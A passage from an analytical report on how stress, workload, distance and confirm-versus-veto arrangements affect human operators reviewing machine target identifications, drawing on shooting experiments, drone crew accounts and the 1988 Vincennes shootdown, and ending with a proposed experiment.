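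Hits fell and false alarms rose as the number of objects grew. A very simple model, in which people take 12 seconds per object, apply the tree correctly to the first ten, and leave the rest to chance, reproduced the measured rates to within ten percentage points. If the model is right, the extra errors came mainly from objects people had no time to judge, and their judgment of the others did not get worse. The analysis left out 10 of the 28 participants because they finished less than 55% of their objects, so the true effect of workload is probably larger.

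The experiment used random guesses for convenience. With a weapon, the outcome for objects the person had not finished judging would depend on whether the person had to approve targets or could only veto them. The table applies the same model to both arrangements.

| Objects in two minutes | Confirm: hits | Confirm: false alarms | Veto: hits | Veto: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 4.6% | 87% | 4.6% |
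| 12 | 73% | 3.8% | 89% | 20% |
| 15 | 58% | 3.1% | 91% | 36% |

Five objects too many would make an operator with a veto allow attacks on more than a third of the harmless ones.

Kaza and colleagues propose sending the operator fewer, better-chosen objects. For each object, the computer compares the expected penalty of deciding by itself with that of a human decision at the current workload, and it refers the objects for which the human would help most. In their second experiment, the penalty was 12 points for a miss and 8 for a false alarm. With those penalties, if the operator follows the tree correctly, referral reduces the expected penalty when the computer estimates the chance that an object is hostile at between about 3% and 83%. Outside that range, the operator would introduce more errors than they removed, because they judge the object afresh without seeing the computer's estimate.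 In a test with 14 participants, choosing objects this way led to clearly lower penalties than referring seven out of every 30 at random.

This method avoids automation bias because the operator never sees the machine's answer. However, the computer decides most cases alone, including those in which it is wrong with high confidence. That may be a worthwhile trade-off in a radar exercise, but it would defeat the purpose of requiring a person to confirm lethal force, unless the computer could only clear objects by itself and had to refer every object it classified as hostile to the operator.

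### Approval times in recent operations

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. This is the best-known claim about how long people spend on a machine's targets, but Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, think it was probably incorrect. They say Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept under the country's rules of engagement.

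The two accounts give different sources for the problem, but they are compatible. A commander who accepts less certain identifications lowers the machine's criterion for everyone who checks its output. Suppose the machine in the earlier example has to flag 97.5% of hostile objects instead of 90%. If its sensitivity stays the same, it will also flag 27% of harmless objects, up from 10%. Only about 28% of the flagged objects will then be hostile, down from half. The person checking them should raise c from 0 to 0.46. If they leave it at 0, they will approve 39 harmless objects instead of 14. So even an operator with plenty of time needs to know the confidence level the commander has chosen.

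More is known about the speed of the American system, Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied on it heavily as American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

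These figures cover the whole process, not the time one person spent on one target. A faster system could leave commanders more time to examine each case if the hours it saves came from collecting and passing on data, or less if the number of targets grows to fill the time. A cut from 2,000 people to 20 means each person answers for about 100 times as much work. Whether that resembles ten objects in two minutes or fifteen depends on how many targets reach each person and how long they have for each. It also matters whether they look at the evidence before seeing the machine's identification, as the cadets did.

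## Supervisors at a distance and the missing threat to oneself

Many people who approve or veto attacks work too far from the target to be hurt. If officers in simulators shoot harmless people because they fear pain, distance should remove that cause of error, although other pressures may take its place. The closest evidence comes from a knife-attack experiment in which police officers sometimes fired at the attacker and sometimes only said when they would fire.

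### Saying when to shoot

In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, Nieuwenhuys, Cañal-Bruland and Oudejans had a suspect approach each officer with either a plastic knife or an electrical one. The electrical knife made officers more anxious and made them fire at the attacker earlier. When they only announced their shot instead of firing, the kind of knife made no clear difference to the timing.

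The officers also underestimated how far away the attacker was, but the electrical knife did not increase this error. Similarly, *No cardiac phase bias for threat-related distance perception under naturalistic conditions*, a virtual-reality study, found no link between how threatening an animal seemed to people and how far away they judged it to be. So the officers' early shots probably weren't caused by the attacker looking closer. The researchers who tested the officers suggest that anxiety made the same distance seem more dangerous. That resembles a lower criterion, but the suspect always had a knife, so the experiment can't measure c or d′.

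Approving an attack from a console resembles announcing a shot more than it resembles pulling a trigger, so remote operators might not show the effect. But people may time a spoken word less precisely than a trigger pull, which could hide a small effect. Officers may also have felt that only a real shot would protect them. An operator's approval resembles a real shot in that it launches a weapon.

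Threat seems to change decisions to shoot even when people don't pull a trigger. In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, participants lay in a brain scanner and shot by pressing a button. Their hearts beat only 68.5 times per minute on average, yet the threat of a shock still made the police recruits shoot people holding phones more often. Pressing the button in time could save them from the shock, much as a real shot might stop an attacker. Danger to oneself therefore seems to matter more than holding a weapon.

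### What distance removes and what may replace it

The best reasons to expect fewer wrongful attacks from a distance are that operators thousands of miles away don't need to protect themselves and may have longer to decide. Threat did not measurably change the criterion in either of the two slow experiments. The lack of a trigger to pull by reflex is a weaker reason, given how the recruits responded with a button.

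But a safe operator can still have strong reasons to fear a miss. Soldiers on the ground may die if a hostile target gets away, and a commander may blame the operator for their deaths. A safe operator can also be short of time, for example if a vehicle is about to enter a crowded street. The best criterion depends on how bad a miss would be, no matter who suffers from it.

Blame could also make operators more reluctant to attack. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people consistently judged harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the outcomes were the same. An operator who shares that view, or expects others to, will hesitate to approve an attack. If the operator has only a veto, the same reluctance to act would let attacks go ahead.

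### What drone crews feel and do

Drone crews do this kind of work from a distance. Campo (2015) describes how a US crew carries out a strike. Once the crew has approval to use weapons, the pilot moves the aircraft into position, chooses a weapon and releases it. The sensor operator keeps the camera on the target and guides the weapon with a laser if necessary. Both watch the video throughout.

Remote operators can react physically as if they were closer. Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes someone who had killed from both a conventional aircraft and a Reaper drone and was surprised to have the same physical reactions, including a dry mouth and a sick feeling. The Intercept (2021) reports that other operators described brief bursts of adrenaline after successful shots in support of friendly troops.

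Threat to comrades may partly replace threat to oneself. Another person Lee quotes justified killing an insurgent on the grounds that it might save allied soldiers. Blair, who flew gunships on three tours in Iraq before he flew drones, and House, a counselor to drone crews, write that watching someone you care about go through something is entirely different from experiencing it yourself. These accounts make it plausible that operators would accept weaker evidence when friendly troops are in danger, but they don't show that it happens.

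Watching a target for a long time can make an operator more reluctant to strike. *The Distance Paradox*, an article in the Royal Air Force's journal, argues that psychological distance from the enemy long grew with physical distance, but that a Reaper drone's camera shows its crew faraway people up close. The Intercept describes an analyst who had watched a man behave like a normal father every day for six months, and found it emotionally difficult when the time came to strike him. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review, lists anxiety about harming bystanders among the burdens of operators who carry out strikes. Sympathy for the target and fear of hitting bystanders should both make an operator demand more evidence.

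C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015) reports that Campo also collected 22 cases in which pilots had authorization to fire but did not, because they thought the situation didn't call for it or the strike would cause too much collateral damage. Crews can therefore hold back even after someone else has approved an attack. But without the number of authorized strikes, this count doesn't give a refusal rate. It also doesn't show how often the pilots were right, and it doesn't cover the wrongful attacks that crews carried out.

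Mental health figures are even less informative about decisions, because a person can judge a target well and still suffer for it afterward. *Drone Personnel* (2017) cites one study that found no significant difference in diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, and another in which 5% of 670 drone pilots were at high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 1% of 751 other pilots. The results may differ because the first study counted diagnoses and the second counted symptoms.

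Much of the strain also has nothing to do with killing. Campo cites a 2011 Air Force study in which 14% to 26% of drone crew members had emotional exhaustion, mainly because of shift work and long hours. Fatigue may be more common than fear at a remote console, and experiments with shocks and cannons don't measure its effects.

### A crew that believed it was under attack

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with about 290 people on board, near the Strait of Hormuz. The cruiser's crew worked at screens but were in danger themselves. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes what happened in the combat information center, the ship's darkened operations room.

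The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military planes also used. A gun had jammed, and a hard turn at high speed threw books and loose equipment to the floor. The plane flew toward the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings. Captain Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats.

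Rogers also had other ships to protect. Fogarty lists the mistaken attack on the US frigate Stark the year before among the influences on the decision. After that attack, commanders received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them first. Even so, Rogers let the plane come to about 10 nautical miles, though he had announced that he would engage at 20.

Expectation may have mattered as much as fear. The crew knew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to the airfield, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. In the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged 150 contacts, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. A crew could easily conclude that a plane they challenged was probably military. But Iran's last confirmed air attack on shipping had been in February, so even a correctly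 identified military plane was very unlikely to be attacking.

### What Aegis showed

The investigation does not support Kahn and colleagues' account, in which the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. That account would make it a case of algorithm aversion. An operator entered the plane into the system as "unknown-assumed enemy", following a standing procedure. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The crew had to determine the type themselves.

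Aegis recorded accurate evidence that the crew failed to use. Its data showed the plane climbing steadily and sending only the kind of identification code that civilian aircraft use. Military planes can send such codes too, so the code did not prove the plane was an airliner. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

The crew's belief that the plane was an F-14 began with a different piece of equipment, on which an operator briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but for almost 90 seconds the device kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield, where Fogarty thinks it probably picked up a military plane on the ground. The crew therefore trusted one machine's reading too much and overlooked better data from another, so neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion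 fully describes the error.

The crew also reported that the plane was descending toward them, although it was climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people already convinced of an attack unconsciously distorted the data to match. The US Department of Defense report also considers simpler explanations, such as an operator reading out the plane's shrinking distance and others mistaking it for altitude. The senior air-defense adviser passed on the report without checking the altitude, which was available on the console in front of him. The ship's large screens could not show altitude.

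The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. The airliner's track number was first 4474, but the system later replaced it with 4131, the number another ship had given the airliner, and assigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

A detail in Fogarty's timeline supports this account. About two minutes before the missiles left, an operator briefly selected a track numbered 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 380. But according to the same timeline, that track disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, apparently before the last reports of a descent. One operator also remembered reporting the altitude repeatedly as the plane came closer, which a single mix-up of numbers doesn't easily explain. The error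 could have started with the renumbering and persisted because of expectation.

The case's implications about threat depend on why the crew made its errors. A calm crew could have asked about the wrong track number, but fear or a strong expectation would have made scenario fulfillment more likely. Crowe argued that none of these errors was critical, because the crew would have treated an unidentified plane as a possible attacker anyway. If he was right, the ship's rules and the danger it faced had already set a very low criterion for firing. But he was also defending the Navy's conduct, and another senior commander thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal.

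Captain Carlson of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, provides a rough comparison. He tracked the same plane and judged that it was no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not report this because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture. He was under less pressure, but he also had better evidence that the plane was harmless, because it was not flying toward his ship.

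The other was the task force commander, aboard a ship docked in Bahrain. He agreed to the attack after the crew of the Vincennes told him an F-14 was approaching, though he told them to warn it first. He had no usable real-time data link and could not check the identification himself. A supervisor's physical safety does little to prevent a wrongful attack if the supervisor hears only the conclusions of people in danger.

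### A lower criterion at the console

Suppose an operator with a d′ of 2 reviews 100 machine identifications, half of them correct. With c at 0, the operator approves attacks on about 8 harmless targets and rejects about 8 hostile ones. If stress moves c to −0.4, the operator approves attacks on about 14 harmless targets and rejects about 4 hostile ones.

The size of this shift, 0.4, is an assumption. If d′ stayed the same, the rise in wrongful shots in the cannon experiment would correspond to a fall in c of about 0.28, and the effect of the wrong update about a gun in Taylor's experiment would correspond to a fall of about 0.9. A shift of 0.4 is therefore plausible for a strong pressure, but no experiment has measured the shift in operators worried about comrades or blame.

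The shift may also be reasonable, since an operator who considers a miss twice as bad as a wrongful attack should set the criterion c at about −0.35. In this example the shift causes six extra wrongful approvals, and it would cause more if correct identifications were rarer. If only 10 of the 100 identifications were correct, the same shift would raise wrongful approvals from about 14 to 25.

### A bias toward acting or toward seeing a threat

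Stress could lower the criterion by making ambiguous targets look hostile, or it could make people readier to act. On a shooting range, both lead to more shots. At a console, greater readiness to act would lead an operator who has to confirm targets to approve more attacks, but it would lead one who can only veto them to stop more.

The table shows wrongful attacks per 100 identifications for the same operator, if each tendency shifts c by 0.4. The last two columns also assume that the operator fails to answer in time in one case in ten, whatever the target.

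| Operator's tendency | Confirm | Veto | Confirm, 10% unanswered | Veto, 10% unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 7 | 12 |
| Sees targets as more hostile | 14 | 14 | 12 | 17 |
| Readier to act | 14 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| More reluctant to act | 4 | 14 | 4 | 17 |

A veto arrangement could therefore protect harmless people from an operator who is too eager to press the button, but that operator also stops about 14 attacks on hostile targets instead of 8. With a hesitant operator, a veto arrangement leads to more than three times as many wrongful attacks as a confirm arrangement.

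Time limits weaken the protection, because lapses alone cause five wrongful attacks in the veto arrangement. In the confirm arrangement, lapses raise the number of hostile targets spared from 8 to 12 for an operator with no bias. Severe stress could cause more lapses by making operators freeze, and many of the Canadian officers said they froze to some degree.

The experiments on threat can't show which tendency is at work. Shooting was the only action available to the officers facing the cannon, the soldiers who saw pairs of figures and the recruits with a button. In the two slow experiments, participants gave a response whichever choice they made, and threat did not measurably shift their criterion. That could be because threat only makes people more ready to act, but the extra time could explain the result just as well.

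A warning that the man was armed made players in the keyboard game shoot more unarmed men, even though they had a key for holding fire as well as one for shooting. A wrong machine identification should similarly affect how people see a target, and so increase wrongful attacks whether the supervisor's role is to approve attacks or to veto them.

### Predictions for remote supervisors

These predictions are inferences from shooting tasks, tests of machine advice and the way the two arrangements work. No participant in the experiments on threat had to confirm or veto a machine's identification.

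| Condition | Predicted errors | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe operator, clear image, plenty of time | Little or no increase in wrongful attacks from stress | Limited: two slow experiments and the spoken responses to the knife |
| Operator under attack, little time, confirm arrangement | More wrongful approvals and fewer misses | Moderate: the cannon and two experiments with shocks |
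| Operator under attack, little time, veto arrangement | More wrongful attacks if targets look more hostile, fewer if the operator is readier to act | None that separates the two |
| Safe operator, comrades in danger | More wrongful attacks and fewer misses, if the operator gives misses more weight | Weak: drone crews' accounts |
| Wrong identification shown before a brief or unclear image | More wrongful attacks in both arrangements | Strong for officers told of a gun, indirect for operators |
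| Heavier blame for wrongful attacks than for misses | Fewer wrongful attacks and more misses | Indirect: rewards shifted decisions in the keyboard game |
| Operator runs out of time | Fewer attacks of both kinds in a confirm arrangement, more in a veto arrangement | Certain by design, but the number of lapses is unknown |

The second and fourth rows matter most for deciding whether distance helps. If danger to comrades shifts the criterion as much as danger to oneself, moving operators away from the battlefield will protect them without making their decisions less biased. If it shifts the criterion less, a remote reviewer could usefully check the decisions of a crew under attack, but would need the original sensor data, which the commander in Bahrain did not have.

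### An experiment that could test them

Experimenters could ask trained operators to review images that a machine has labeled hostile, with a random half of the labels wrong. Each operator would work in both arrangements and under three conditions: no threat, a possible shock to themselves, and a possible shock to a consenting teammate they can see on a screen. A shock would follow only if a hostile target got away, since that is how a miss causes harm in combat. The time limit would be two seconds in some blocks and ten in others.

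Using both arrangements would separate the two tendencies. If t is the shift toward seeing targets as hostile and a is the shift toward acting, c should fall by t + a when operators confirm attacks and by t − a when they veto them. The average of the two falls gives t, and half the difference between them gives a. For example, if threat lowered c by 0.5 in the confirm arrangement and by 0.1 in the veto arrangement, t would be 0.3 and a would be 0.2.

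This calculation assumes that the arrangement doesn't change how hostile the targets look. The experimenters could check this with a third version where the operator must press one key to attack and another to spare the target. A general readiness to act would then favor neither answer, so any shift in c should match t.

Each operator would need to make about 100 decisions in each of the 12 combinations of threat, arrangement and time limit, which would take about two hours at most, spread over several sessions. If operators' true values of a varied with a standard deviation of 0.25, testing about 70 operators would give an 80% chance of detecting an average a of 0.1 between two threat conditions at one time limit. The experimenters should measure anxiety during the task, not only afterward as in the camouflage experiment.

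They should also record unanswered cases separately from decisions, so that slow operators in the veto arrangement aren't mistaken for being eager to attack. A follow-up could make hostile targets rare and the machine usually right, as they might be in real use, to test whether the same operators still check each target carefully after hundreds of correct labels.
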